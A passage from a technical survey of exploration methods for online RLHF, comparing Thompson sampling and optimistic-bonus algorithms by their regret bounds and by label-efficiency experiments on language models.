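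Suppose there are a million functions and 10,000 rounds. Standard Thompson sampling has a 99% chance of never trying action 2. With $\lambda = 1/\sqrt{T} = 0.01$, feel-good sampling has about a 99% chance of trying it within the first 2,000 rounds. Zhang suggests that starting with a larger $\lambda$ and gradually reducing it would work even better in this example, but keeps $\lambda$ constant in the analysis.

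With this term, Thompson sampling reaches the best possible frequentist rate for a finite set of functions, $\sqrt{KT\log N}$. For linear rewards, earlier frequentist bounds grew as $d^{3/2}$ for Thompson sampling and as $d$ for optimistic methods, a tenfold difference for 100 features. Feel-good sampling removes this difference, but it makes the posterior harder to sample from. The modified posterior generally has no exact formula, even in simple problems where the standard posterior does.

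Zhang's example is less of a problem for some of the language model methods, because they have to pick two different responses. With only two actions, Dwaracherla and colleagues' redraw compares action 1 with action 2 in the first round. Variance selection does the same, since only a comparison with action 2 has an uncertain outcome. Li and colleagues' method doesn't redraw, so without the feel-good term it would usually compare action 1 with itself and learn nothing. This is only one example, but it suggests that requiring two different responses can partly replace the feel-good term.

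### Feel-good sampling with comparisons

Li and colleagues extended the feel-good result to contextual dueling bandits. They assume that the reward is $\theta^\top\phi(x,y)$, where the feature vector $\phi(x,y)$ has Euclidean norm at most 1 and the weight vector $\theta$ has norm at most $B$. If the learner samples exactly from the modified posterior and sets the strength of the feel-good term to $\mu = 1/(10e^B\sqrt{T})$, its expected regret is of order $d\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. The bound is frequentist and covers the regret from both displayed responses.

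They also prove that when the available responses include every feature vector of length at most 1, any algorithm has regret of at least order $d\sqrt{T}$ for some reward function. Two optimistic algorithms, MaxInP and CoLSTIM, reach the same rate as feel-good sampling.

The proof has four main steps.

1. Split each round's regret into two parts for each draw $j$:
$$R_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{2}\big(\mathrm{BE}_t^j - \mathrm{FG}_t^j\big).$$
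$\mathrm{BE}$, the Bellman error, is the amount by which a draw overestimates its own response's margin over the other response. $\mathrm{FG}$ is the amount by which the largest margin the draw promises exceeds the largest true margin.
2. Bound the Bellman error. This is difficult because each draw picks a response that it may itself overrate. A decoupling inequality replaces the error with $d\lambda$ plus $1/(4\lambda)$ times the average squared error of a fresh draw on the same two responses. Here $\lambda$ is any positive number. The labels limit the squared error.
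3. Replace the draw in $\mathrm{FG}$ with a fresh one as well. This is possible because $\mathrm{FG}$ depends only on one draw and on the response that the other draw chose, and the two draws are independent given the earlier labels.
4. Add up the rounds. The modified posterior gives little weight to functions that fit badly without promising much, which limits the total to roughly $d/\mu$ plus a term proportional to $\mu T$. Choosing $\mu$ proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$ balances the two and gives the $\sqrt{T}$ rate.

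The method uses two separate draws to provide the independence in step 3. Optimistic algorithms usually choose the second response by how much it differs from the first, so their two choices are not independent.

The full bound, with its constants, is very loose. With $B = 1$, ten features and a uniform prior, it stays above $2T$ until about 4.5 million rounds. Regret over $T$ rounds can't exceed $2T$ anyway, because rewards here lie between −1 and 1.

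Li and colleagues' simulations lasted 2,500 rounds, with 32 actions and 5, 10 or 15 features. Feel-good sampling had much lower regret than MaxInP, CoLSTIM and a third optimistic method, even though MaxInP and CoLSTIM have the same theoretical rate as feel-good sampling. It also did well without the feel-good term. The worst case that the term guards against may therefore be uncommon, at least in problems with randomly generated features.

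When there are few responses to choose from, optimistic methods have a better bound. Two of them, Sta'D and SupCoLSTIM, have regret of order $\sqrt{dT\log K}$ for $K$ actions. With 1,000 features and 100 actions, that is about 15 times smaller than $d\sqrt{T}$, ignoring constants and other logarithms. Li and colleagues reply that the number of actions is more often exponential in $d$, as it is when every possible text counts as an action. A system that picks from 100 sampled candidates has $K = 100$, but the smaller bound then applies to regret against the best of those candidates, not the best possible text.

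### Beyond linear rewards

In *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, Feng and Fu (2025) study problems in which each response is a sequence of $H$ steps. In every round, the learner draws one value function from the posterior and follows the best policy for it. An annotator then compares the resulting response with one from the previous round's policy. Feng and Fu prove a regret bound of order $\sqrt{T}$ for any class of functions with a low Bellman eluder dimension, which measures how many times a function that fits the earlier data can still make a large error in a new situation.

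The main analysis assumes that the learner knows how each step changes the situation. This assumption holds for text, where each step adds a token to the text so far.

The proof relies on Bayesian regret. Given the labels so far, the true function and the learner's draw have the same distribution, so the best achievable value is the same on average under both. The regret then depends on how much each draw overestimates the value of the policy it selects. Feng and Fu control this overestimate with a result from Wu and Sun (2023), who applied Thompson sampling to preferences by learning a model of the environment. The result limits how much two posterior draws can differ on the data the learner collects.

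The bound holds only if the function class includes every average that a posterior could produce. Feng and Fu note that a finite class may need up to $2^T$ functions to meet this condition, because $T$ binary labels have $2^T$ possible outcomes. The logarithm of the class size then grows in proportion to $T$, and so does the regret bound. Linear functions avoid this problem, since an average of linear functions is also linear. The average of two neural networks is generally not a network of the same size, so it is unclear whether the result covers transformers.

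### Guarantees for optimistic bonuses

Bai and colleagues prove a $\sqrt{T}$ bound for the optimistic objective from which they derive COPO. They assume linear rewards and one new comparison per round. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret on the KL-penalised objective is at most

$$C_1\sqrt{T}\,\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2}+\lambda B^2}\;\sqrt{d\log\!\left(1+\frac{4T}{d\lambda}\right)},$$

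where $C_1$ is a constant and $\lambda = 4$. The rate is therefore about $d\sqrt{T}/\gamma$. This is a frequentist bound, like Li and colleagues', but it scores the policy instead of the displayed responses.

The theorem may need a condition that Bai and colleagues don't state. Before the theorem, they bound the loss in a single round by a multiplier times the uncertainty norm of the policy's average features. Suppose one feature equals 0.5 for every response. Comparisons give no information about this feature, because its difference between two responses is always zero, so with $\lambda = 4$ the norm never falls below 0.25. The multiplier never falls below $4CB$, where $C$ is the constant in their confidence bound. The single-round bound is therefore always at least $CB$, and summing it over $T$ rounds gives a total proportional to $T$.

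This shows that the single-round bounds don't add up to $\sqrt{T}$ without further argument. It doesn't show that the learner's regret is linear, since a feature shared by every response can't affect which one is best. Measuring features relative to a baseline would remove the problem. The optimistic method in Wu and colleagues' simulations does this by subtracting the reference policy's average features.

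Xie and colleagues' guarantee for XPO covers general policy classes and treats a response as a sequence of tokens. It bounds the number of comparisons the method needs to find a good policy. According to *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, this bound grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, as do all earlier bounds of this kind under the Bradley–Terry model.

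### The cost of near-certain labels

The exponential factor comes from the logistic function. Suppose a weak response has reward 0, a good one 8 and an excellent one 10. The good response beats the weak one 99.97% of the time, and the excellent response beats it 99.995% of the time. An annotator would need about 3,000 comparisons, on average, to see the good response lose to the weak one once. Comparing the good and excellent responses directly is much more informative, because the excellent one wins 88% of the time.

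To convert an error in a win probability into an error in a reward difference, the proofs divide by the slope of the logistic function. At a reward difference of $z$, this multiplies the error by

$$\frac{1}{\sigma'(z)} = 2 + e^{z} + e^{-z}.$$

The factor is 4 at $z=0$, about 5.1 at $z=1$, 150 at $z=5$ and 22,000 at $z=10$.

In Bai and colleagues' theorem, the factor is $1/\gamma = 2+e^B+e^{-B}$, which is about 150 when $B = 5$. But their assumptions allow rewards from $-B$ to $B$, so two responses can differ by $2B$, and the factor for that difference is about 22,000. Li and colleagues' bound also allows differences of $2B$, but it contains only $e^B$ because their choice of $\mu$ reduces an $e^{2B}$ term to its square root.

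Feng and Fu's bound grows in proportion to a constant $\kappa$, the inverse of the smallest slope that can occur. A second constant, $\bar\kappa$, is the inverse of the largest slope and matters much less. They state that both equal 2 for the logistic function, which is incorrect. The largest slope is 1/4, so $\bar\kappa = 4$. Reward differences can reach $H$ under their assumptions, so

$$\kappa = 2 + e^{H} + e^{-H}.$$

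If a whole response counts as one step, $\kappa$ is about 5.1. If each of 100 tokens is a step with its own reward between 0 and 1, $\kappa$ is about $2.7\times10^{43}$, and the bound has no practical value.

The 2025 paper on avoiding this scaling proposes an optimistic algorithm called SE-POPO, which explores to raise the policy's win rate against a comparison policy rather than the policy's reward. The comparison policy is initially the reference policy. After a fixed number of rounds, the algorithm replaces it with the policy learned so far, which is better by at least a constant amount when there is still much to gain. Repeating this about $R_{\max}$ times, where $R_{\max}$ is the reward range, keeps the two sides of each comparison close enough for the labels to be informative.

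To get within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable reward, SE-POPO needs a number of comparisons of order

$$\frac{d\,R_{\max}^{7}\,\log|\mathcal{R}|}{\varepsilon^2},$$

apart from logarithmic factors, where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of reward functions under consideration. A seventh power is still large. A regret bound with the logistic factor in front of $\sqrt{T}$ implies a number of comparisons proportional to the square of that factor. For a range of 5, the square is about 23,000 and the seventh power is 78,000. For a range of 10, the figures are 485 million and 10 million. The polynomial bound is therefore a clear improvement only when annotators find some responses overwhelmingly better than others.

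The theorem also assumes that win probabilities are linear in the features, although an appendix extends it to other functions. It further requires a bound on the KL divergence of the best policy from the reference policy. If a prompt has one best response, this divergence is $-\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ of that response, or about 7 for a probability of 0.001 and 69 for $10^{-30}$. A rare best response therefore weakens the guarantee much less than it would for a learner that had to wait for the reference policy to produce it.

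*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a line of work that avoids the exponential factor by optimising regret in preferences. The Thompson sampling bounds from Li and colleagues and from Feng and Fu still contain the factor, so the proven results favour optimism on this point.

### When greedy sampling is enough

Wu and colleagues' $\log T$ bound for greedy sampling, which uses no exploration bonus, grows more slowly than Bai and colleagues' bound on the same KL-penalised objective. The reason is that the penalty makes small reward errors less costly. If $\hat r$ is the estimated reward, the policy that is optimal for it loses at most

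$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat r - r^*)^2\big],$$

where the average is over a policy between the learned one and the optimal one. Without a penalty, the loss is roughly proportional to the error itself. Suppose the error in round $t$ is $1/\sqrt{t}$. Over 10,000 rounds, the errors add up to about 199, but their squares add up to only 9.8.

This advantage comes from the KL penalty, not from being greedy. Wu and colleagues point out that an optimistic algorithm also has a $\log T$ bound, without the extra factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ in their bound for the greedy one. In their simulations, with six actions, five features and $\beta = 1$, the greedy learner had only slightly higher regret than the optimistic one. The extra factor is only about 2.7 at that value of $\beta$.

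The factor $e^{1/\beta}$ also determines when the logarithmic rate is useful. If the bounds were otherwise equal, $e^{1/\beta}\log T$ would fall below $\sqrt{T}$ after about 200 rounds at $\beta = 1$, but only after about 340 billion rounds at $\beta = 0.1$.

Kang's proof that the total loss is bounded starts from the assumed margins. They imply that a reward function with the wrong top response loses at least some fixed amount on average, and fits the preferences worse by at least another fixed amount. The probability of fitting such a function therefore falls exponentially as comparisons accumulate. If that probability halved every 100 rounds, for example, the learner would pick the wrong function in only about 145 rounds in total. The proof establishes that the two fixed amounts are positive but doesn't calculate them, so we can't use it to work out how large the total loss is.

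Kang proves a similar result for offline training. Comparisons sampled entirely from the reference policy are enough to make the expected loss exponentially small. Under these assumptions, the developer doesn't need exploration or even online data to get that rate.

Zhang's two-action example helps explain how a KL penalty can replace exploration in these results. The example meets Kang's margin requirement because every function's best action leads by at least 0.1. Suppose a greedy learner with a KL penalty learns from comparisons between pairs of actions, and the reference policy picks each action half the time. Under a wrong function, action 2 scores at most 0.5 below action 1. At $\beta = 0.1$, the learner's policy still picks action 2 at least 0.7% of the time, so at least 1.3% of pairs contain both actions. At $\beta = 0.01$, that probability can fall to $2\times10^{-22}$, and the learner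 may never try action 2.

Wu and colleagues' method avoids even this problem because it takes the second response from the reference policy, so about half of the comparisons would include action 2 whatever the value of $\beta$. This would not help if the reference policy rarely produced action 2.

Exploration is therefore unnecessary for these rates under the following conditions:

- $\beta$ stays fixed and is not too small.
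- The reference policy produces good responses often enough for annotators to compare them.
- The true reward belongs to the class that the learner considers, and the learner finds the exact best fit and policy in every round.
- Rewards have a limited range.

In Wu and colleagues' paper, the last condition is stricter than it looks. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so under the Bradley–Terry model no response can beat another more than 73% of the time. A correct answer to a factual question would normally beat a wrong one much more often than that.

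SE-POPO's theorem applies to a different setting, in which $\beta$ must shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{T}$ and the policy is scored by reward alone. With 10,000 rounds, $\beta$ is then below 0.01, and the factor in the greedy bound exceeds $e^{100}$. The case for exploration is therefore stronger when the aligned model should move far from the reference.

In the table, "policy" means that the result scores the KL-penalised objective, and $B$ limits the length of the weights.

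| Result | Setting | Main assumptions | Rate | Kind of regret | What the learner must compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Liu | Dueling bandit | $K$ fixed actions | $K^2\log T$ | Frequentist | Win probabilities for every pair |
| Zhang | Bandit with numerical rewards | $K$ actions, $N$ functions including the truth | $\sqrt{KT\log N}$ | Frequentist | Draw from the feel-good posterior |
| Li and colleagues | Contextual dueling bandit | Linear rewards | $e^B d\sqrt{T}$ | Frequentist | Two draws from the feel-good posterior and the best response for each |
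| Feng and Fu | Comparisons of $H$-step sequences | Low Bellman eluder dimension, closed function class | $\kappa\sqrt{T}$ | Bayesian | Exact posterior draw and its best policy |
| Bai and colleagues (COPO) | Contextual bandit with comparisons | Linear rewards | $d\sqrt{T}/\gamma$ | Frequentist, policy | Policy with the highest confidence bound |
| Xie and colleagues (XPO) | Comparisons of token sequences | Policy class contains the optimum | Comparisons exponential in reward range | Frequentist, policy | Exact minimum of DPO loss plus bonus |
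| *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling* (SE-POPO) | Contextual bandit with comparisons | Linear win probabilities, shrinking $\beta$ | $dR_{\max}^7/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons | Frequentist, final policy's reward | Exact optimum of fit plus preference bonus |
| Wu and colleagues (greedy) | Contextual bandit with comparisons | Rewards from 0 to 1, fixed $\beta$ | $e^{1/\beta}\log T$ | Frequentist, policy | Exact best fit and its policy |
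| Kang (greedy) | Contextual bandit with comparisons | Fixed margin for every best response, fixed $\beta$ | Bounded | Frequentist, top-ranked response | Exact best fit and its policy |

### From exact algorithms to working systems

The Thompson sampling theorems assume exact draws from a posterior, but language model systems choose from a small ensemble. In Zhang's example, an ensemble of ten members drawn at random from the 1,000 functions has a 99% chance of missing the true one. Exact Thompson sampling would eventually draw the true function. Every member of an ensemble without it ranks action 1 highest, and labels on action 1 provide no evidence for changing any member's prediction for action 2. A system that took only actions ranked highest by some member would then have regret proportional to $T$. Adding the feel-good term wouldn't help, because it can only change the weights of functions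 already in the ensemble.

Qin and colleagues analysed ensemble sampling in 2022, but only for linear bandits. Their result doesn't cover ensembles of nonlinear heads that learn from comparisons, let alone ones whose backbone also changes during training. Feng and Fu acknowledge that sampling from the posterior is the bottleneck in their algorithm, and that approximate sampling can perform similarly in practice but has no guarantee. Even Li and colleagues' simulations approximate the posterior, using Langevin sampling with a shrinking step size.

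The language model systems also leave out parts of the algorithms that the theorems cover. Neither SEA nor the method of Dwaracherla and colleagues uses the feel-good term, so Li and colleagues' bound wouldn't apply to them even if their ensembles were exact. Both methods also look for the best response among a few sampled candidates. If those candidates are always at least 0.1 worse than the best possible text, regret against that text grows by at least 0.1 per round, however well the learner chooses.

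For the optimistic method, Bai and colleagues' theorem covers a learner that finds the policy with the highest confidence bound after every new comparison. It doesn't cover COPO's hand-set weight or errors in COPO's learned counts. COPO also runs only three iterations, too few for a bound on long-run growth to mean much, and the KL-penalised objective changes after each iteration because the reference policy does.

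XPO's theorem assumes that the learner minimizes its loss exactly in every round, whereas developers take a limited number of gradient steps.

More computation could narrow some of these gaps, since a larger and more varied ensemble would come closer to a true posterior. More accurate counts wouldn't bring COPO closer to its theorem in the same way, because the theorem's bonus depends on which differences between responses annotators have tested.

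## What have experiments on language models found?

The theorems don't establish whether Thompson sampling or a count-based bonus works better for a language model, so the practical case for each depends on experiments. Most of the results below come from four studies whose methods are described above. These studies cover models with up to 9 billion parameters, and all of them use another model in place of human annotators.

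| Study | Model that writes the responses | Source of labels | Responses sampled per prompt | Labels between updates | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Gemini Nano, fixed | Reward model built on Gemini Pro | 100 | 32 | Win rate over Gemini Nano |
| Liu and colleagues (SEA) | Pythia with 1, 2.8 or 6.9 billion parameters | Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters | 20 | 128 | Win rate over the starting model or reference summaries |
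| Bai and colleagues (COPO) | Zephyr 7B and Llama-3 8B | PairRM, a ranking model with 0.4 billion parameters | 1, plus two stored | About 20,000 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
| Asghari and colleagues | Gemma 9B | Reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro | 16 | 64 | Win rate over Gemma before alignment |

### Double Thompson sampling with a fixed language model

In 2024, Dwaracherla and colleagues reported what they believed were the first results to show a substantial benefit from active exploration in tuning large language models. They used a simulated annotator's labels to train a reward model and left the language model, Gemini Nano, unchanged. At test time, the reward model picked the best of 100 Gemini Nano responses to each of 2,048 prompts. The win rate was the average probability that the simulated annotator would prefer this pick to an ordinary Gemini Nano response.

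The experiments compared passive exploration, infomax and double Thompson sampling with a fourth method, Boltzmann exploration. Like infomax and double Thompson sampling, Boltzmann exploration chose from 100 candidate responses, but it used a single reward estimate $r$ and picked each response with probability proportional to $e^{r/\tau}$. It worked best with a small temperature $\tau$, which concentrates the choice on the highest-scoring candidates.

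Averaged over five random seeds, double Thompson sampling reached the highest win rate. It matched the win rate that passive exploration reached with 30,000 labels, using about a tenth as many. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind. Boltzmann exploration did best among the methods that ignored uncertainty, but double Thompson sampling did much better.

The Boltzmann result helps separate the effect of uncertainty from the effect of having more candidates. If the rewards of sampled responses follow a normal distribution, the better of two averages 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 averages 2.5. At test time, the reward model has to rank the top responses among 100, and passive pairs rarely include responses that good. Some of the gain over passive exploration therefore probably comes from training on responses like those in the test. That can't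 explain the gain over Boltzmann exploration, which also chose high-scoring responses from 100 candidates.

Dwaracherla and colleagues illustrate the difference with one prompt and two responses, of which the simulated annotator prefers the first 57.5% of the time. Both reward models wrongly favoured the second response at some point, but the ensemble's range of plausible predictions still included values above 50%. After 40,000 labels, the ensemble correctly favoured the first response, while the Boltzmann learner still favoured the second.

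The tenfold saving in labels depends on the win rate at which we compare the methods, because every method's win rate levelled off. Suppose passive exploration needs 30,000 labels to reach 69% and levels off at 70%, while another method needs 3,000 labels to reach 69% and levels off at 72%. The saving is tenfold at 69% and infinite at 71%, which passive exploration never reaches, but the final win rates differ by only two points. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that the advantage of exploration grows with the amount of data, though they call their plots inconclusive. They attribute the levelling off to the reward model's limited capacity.

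### When the language model learns as well

Later in 2024, Liu and colleagues tested a system in which the language model also learned. They started from Pythia models already trained to summarise Reddit posts and limited each method to 50,000 labels. They trained the policy with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, and ran each experiment with three random seeds.

Passive online training beat offline training at all three model sizes and with all three training methods (DPO, IPO and SLiC), and SEA beat both. With DPO, SEA matched the win rates of passive online training using a fifth to half as many labels. At 1 billion parameters, the offline versions of all three methods won about 70% of comparisons with the starting model, but adding SEA's exploration helped DPO much more than it helped IPO or SLiC.

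SEA's developers then removed parts of the method from the 1-billion-parameter model to see which ones mattered. Choosing responses with the ensemble beat passive exploration, and training the policy on extra labels from the ensemble improved it further. These versions ranked in the same order when the reward model also chose among several responses at test time. A version that kept the language model fixed, as Dwaracherla and colleagues had done, stopped improving once its reward model had converged, which supports the developers' objection to sampling from a fixed policy.

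The ensemble's extra labels can explain only part of the saving. After the first 1,000 samples, the ensemble supplies about 30% of the labels, so the policy trains on roughly 143 pairs for every 100 that the annotator labels. Even if the ensemble's labels were as good as the annotator's, we would expect them to reduce the number of annotator labels needed by a factor of about 1.4, not 2 to 5.

The number of candidates is harder to rule out as a cause of the improvement, because SEA chose from 20 responses while passive training used two. Liu and colleagues did not test a version that chose from 20 responses using a single reward estimate, as Boltzmann exploration does. Their experiments therefore show that the whole selection step helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from representing uncertainty.

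SEA's reward model probably also had a head start. Its backbone comes from *LLM-Blender* (2023), which introduced PairRM, a model for ranking responses. If the backbone is PairRM with its final layer removed, SEA's heads started with features learned from other preference data. Passive DPO has no reward model, so it doesn't get this benefit.

### The best selection rule depends on the goal

Liu and colleagues also compared three selection rules within SEA. This was a more controlled test because the rest of the system stayed the same. They scored the responses each rule showed to the annotator during training, and separately tested the current model on new prompts.

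| Rule | Quality of responses shown during training | Improvement of the model on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Two Thompson draws | Best | Slowest |
| One Thompson draw, then variance selection | Intermediate | Fastest |
| Both responses chosen for variance | Worst | Intermediate |

The results are consistent with the distinction between the explore-and-exploit and best-policy settings. Choosing both responses by Thompson sampling served a simulated user best, but choosing one by Thompson sampling and the other by variance produced a better model from the same number of labels.

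However, information may not be the only reason. Liu and colleagues point out that two Thompson draws tend to select responses of similar quality, which gives DPO a weaker training signal. DPO raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, so when the two texts are nearly the same, the changes almost cancel. A rule that selects contrasting responses would train the policy faster even if its labels gave the reward model no extra information.

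This could also explain an apparent disagreement between the two 2024 studies. Dwaracherla and colleagues found that double Thompson sampling eventually performed much better than pure variance selection, while Liu and colleagues found that pure variance selection produced a good final model faster than two Thompson draws. In the study with a fixed language model, labels were useful only for ranking the top responses among 100, so labels on poor responses were largely wasted. In SEA, each pair also trained the policy, so comparing a good response with a poor one was useful in itself. The variance rules also differed, with SEA using the reward difference instead of the win probability.

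### Fewer than 20,000 labels against 200,000

By 2026, the Google DeepMind group had moved from a fixed Gemini Nano to a Gemma model that learned throughout training. Asghari and colleagues used prompts on topics such as writing, coding and science, and set aside 1,000 for tuning and 1,000 for the final test.

The exploring version of Asghari and colleagues' method used fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline training on 200,000. The group had favoured double Thompson sampling in 2024, but this method selects responses by variance, as infomax does, instead of by Thompson sampling. The study compares it only with three methods that use no uncertainty estimate, so it doesn't show that variance selection is better than double Thompson sampling.

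Three differences might make variance selection work better here than it did in 2024. The candidates come from a policy that keeps improving, so fewer of them are poor responses that would waste a label. The ensemble has 100 members instead of 10, and the reward model's backbone learns from the labels.

The tenfold saving in labels combines the benefits of online training and exploration. The periodic, plain online and exploring versions all did much better than offline training, and the exploring version did best. The cleanest test of selection in these studies compares the plain online version, which labels random pairs, with the exploring version, which labels high-variance pairs. Both sample the same number of responses and train the policy in nearly the same way. The exploring version also has a more complex reward head, but Asghari and colleagues found that such a head didn't improve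 the other versions. They describe the gains from online learning and from exploration as both enormous. They plot the win rates of all four versions but don't state how many labels selection saves by itself.

The online and offline versions differ in more than the timing of the labels. The online version trains its policy partly on the responses with the highest and lowest estimated rewards among sixteen, while the offline version uses random pairs. The online version also adds a small positive constant, which the group calls an affirmative nudge, to the signal that raises or lowers each response's probability. Without this nudge, performance collapsed after some number of batches. Lowering the learning rate or returning to an earlier version of the policy also prevented the collapse, but gave worse results.

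The group also tried training the policy directly on comparisons, without a reward model. Their best result was somewhat better than offline training but fell far short of the online version. This raises doubts about methods built on online DPO, including COPO and XPO, although the group didn't test those methods' exploration bonuses.

### The projected thousandfold saving

Asghari and colleagues also project that with a million labels, their method would match offline training on a billion. This 1,000-fold saving is an extrapolation. They fit the win rate $w$ after $n$ labels with the curve

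$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b},$$

where $a$ is the number of labels at which the model draws level with the baseline and $b$ controls how fast it improves after that. They fit $a$ and $b$ separately for the offline and exploring versions.

The projection depends heavily on the two values of $b$. Assuming the saving is exactly tenfold at 20,000 labels, it reaches 1,000-fold at a million only if the exploring version's $b$ is about 2.2 times the offline version's. The saving would be about 70-fold with a ratio of 1.5 and would stay at tenfold with equal values.

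The curve also assumes that both versions keep improving toward a win rate of 100%. In the group's 2024 experiments, results levelled off well before a million labels, though with a much smaller reward model. A billion labels is 5,000 times the largest number used to train the offline version in the study. The measured tenfold saving is therefore much better supported than the projection.

### Count-based exploration on AlpacaEval

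Bai and colleagues tested COPO on final quality rather than on how few labels it needed. They ran three rounds on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 60,000 preference pairs, and compared COPO with online DPO and SELM. Their main measure was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a GPT-4 model compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. Such judges tend to favour longer answers, so the benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the win rate would be if the answers were equally long.

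| Model and method | Length-controlled win rate, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Raw win rate, round 3 | Average length, round 3 (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, online DPO | 20.5 | 22.1 | 22.2 | 19.9 | 1,717 |
| Zephyr, SELM | 20.5 | 21.8 | 24.3 | 21.1 | 1,694 |
| Zephyr, COPO | 26.4 | 27.2 | 26.9 | 23.6 | 1,739 |
| Llama-3, online DPO | 30.9 | 33.9 | 33.2 | 32.2 | 1,930 |
| Llama-3, SELM | 31.1 | 33.5 | 34.7 | 34.8 | 1,948 |
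| Llama-3, COPO | 33.7 | 34.3 | 35.5 | 32.9 | 1,930 |

COPO had the highest length-controlled win rate on both models after three rounds, but SELM led on the raw win rate by almost two points on Llama-3. COPO's answers were longer than the baselines' on Zephyr but not on Llama-3. Its length-controlled score on Zephyr fell slightly in the last round, as its answers grew from 1,655 to 1,739 characters.

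The timing of COPO's lead doesn't fit well with the idea that exploration found better data. On Zephyr, COPO was already 5.9 points ahead of both baselines after round 1. But the starting model writes that round's new responses before any training with the bonus, so the bonus couldn't have improved them. Over the next two rounds, when it could have, COPO gained less than either baseline on both models, though its higher score after round 1 may have made further gains harder.

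A difference in training may explain part of the early lead. Bai and colleagues trained COPO with low-rank adapters to save computation, while the baseline results come from training all the weights. They take this as evidence that COPO works well with less computation. But the adapters could also have improved the results, for example by limiting how far the policy moved on a small dataset. The bonus could also have helped in round 1 by changing how the policy learned from the same data.

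Bai and colleagues repeated the Llama-3 experiment with three values of COPO's bonus weight $\alpha$. Comparing these runs gives a better estimate of the bonus's effect.

| $\alpha$ | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 32.9 | 33.2 | 33.8 |
| 0.1 | 33.7 | 34.3 | 35.5 |
| 0.5 | 33.7 | 34.6 | 34.8 |

After round 1, COPO led online DPO by 2.8 points with a bonus weight of 0.1 and by 2.0 points with a weight of 0.01, so most of the early lead remained when the bonus was ten times weaker. The comparison doesn't include a run with no bonus, which would show how much of the lead comes from the rest of the training setup. By round 3, raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.1 added 1.8 points, about 1.0 of which appeared after round 1. We would expect this later gain if the bonus led to better data.

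A weight of 0.5 gave a lower final score. According to Bai and colleagues, a large weight makes the policy produce novel responses in the first two rounds, while a small one makes it explore too little. All three weights gave higher final scores than online DPO, but 0.01 gave a lower one than SELM. The weight comparison uses the same benchmark as the main result, so choosing the best of the three slightly overstates COPO's performance.

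These differences are also small relative to the benchmark's uncertainty. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate of 35% has a standard error of up to about 1.7 points. Comparing two models on the same prompts cancels some of this error, but COPO's lead over SELM on Llama-3 is only 0.9 points. The table also gives only one score for each model.

### Better evidence for the bonus when data are scarce

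The strongest support for COPO comes from a test that used only 20% of the preference data. After round 1 with Llama-3, COPO scored 28.3%, compared with 27.8% for SELM and 26.6% for online DPO. By round 3, COPO had gained 3.5 points, SELM 1.4, and online DPO 1.6. COPO's lead therefore grew in the rounds where the bonus could affect the data, whereas it did not with the full dataset.

That pattern makes sense if exploration helps most when the stored answers cover few kinds of response. But each round adds only one new response per prompt, and Bai and colleagues generate it at a temperature of zero, so the model always picks the most probable next token. The bonus can therefore add a new kind of answer only if it makes that answer the model's default.

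Two further tests on Llama-3 compare the bonus with other ways of improving the data. Best-of-5 sampling raised online DPO's final score from 33.2% to 34.1%, compared with COPO's 35.5%. Extra candidates achieved some of the same gain but required generating more responses. Replacing PairRM with ArmoRM, a ranking model with 8 billion parameters, raised scores much more, to 39.2% for SELM and 41.8% for COPO. Better labels helped more than either exploration method and widened COPO's lead over SELM from 0.9 to 2.6 points. Bai and colleagues suggest that COPO benefits more because a wider range of responses needs a more accurate ranker.

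The bonus also helped KTO, a training method that learns from responses marked as good or bad. After three rounds, the length-controlled win rate was 37.1% with the bonus and 35.9% without it. The lead shrank here as well, from 2.1 points after round 1 to 1.2 points after round 3.

On other tests, COPO's advantage was consistent but mostly small. The Llama-3 versions of COPO, SELM and online DPO scored 8.32, 8.25 and 8.18 on MT-Bench, which rates two-turn conversations out of 10. They averaged 65.2, 65.0 and 64.8 on six academic benchmarks, while the Zephyr versions averaged 59.9, 58.9 and 58.4.

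### Thompson sampling against optimistic bonuses

The most direct comparison of Thompson sampling with an optimistic bonus in these studies is between SEA and XPO. Liu and colleagues reimplemented XPO and another method, APL, so that both updated as often as SEA. APL, which Muldrew and colleagues introduced in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024), selects pairs using the difference between the two responses' implicit DPO rewards, without an ensemble.

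SEA beat both XPO and APL at every model size. XPO ended slightly ahead of passive online DPO at 1 billion parameters but not at the larger sizes. APL needed far fewer labels than passive training at 1 billion parameters, but this advantage shrank as model size increased, and at 6.9 billion APL and passive training performed almost the same.

Liu and colleagues then repeated the comparison with GPT-4o-mini choosing between the responses. This test is more realistic because GPT-4o-mini compares texts directly and its choices are somewhat random. SEA again learned fastest and reached the highest win rate, but XPO and APL changed places. APL learned quickly at first before passive training overtook it, while XPO eventually stabilized and finished above passive training. The results also varied more between runs.

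SEA outperformed XPO on this task, but the two systems differ in more than their approach to exploration. SEA has a reward model, 20 candidates per prompt and extra labels from its ensemble, none of which XPO uses. Liu and colleagues also ran XPO and APL with the settings recommended in the original papers, whose experiments used only a few large rounds. SEA's setup updates the policy hundreds of times, so other settings might have suited XPO and APL better.

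SEA and COPO were not tested head to head in these studies. The SEA experiments came before COPO, and Bai and colleagues did not include a Thompson sampling method among their baselines. The two can be compared only indirectly, through XPO and SELM, which add nearly the same term to the DPO loss. SEA clearly beat XPO, and COPO beat SELM by a small margin, which might suggest that SEA is better, though such an indirect comparison is weak evidence.

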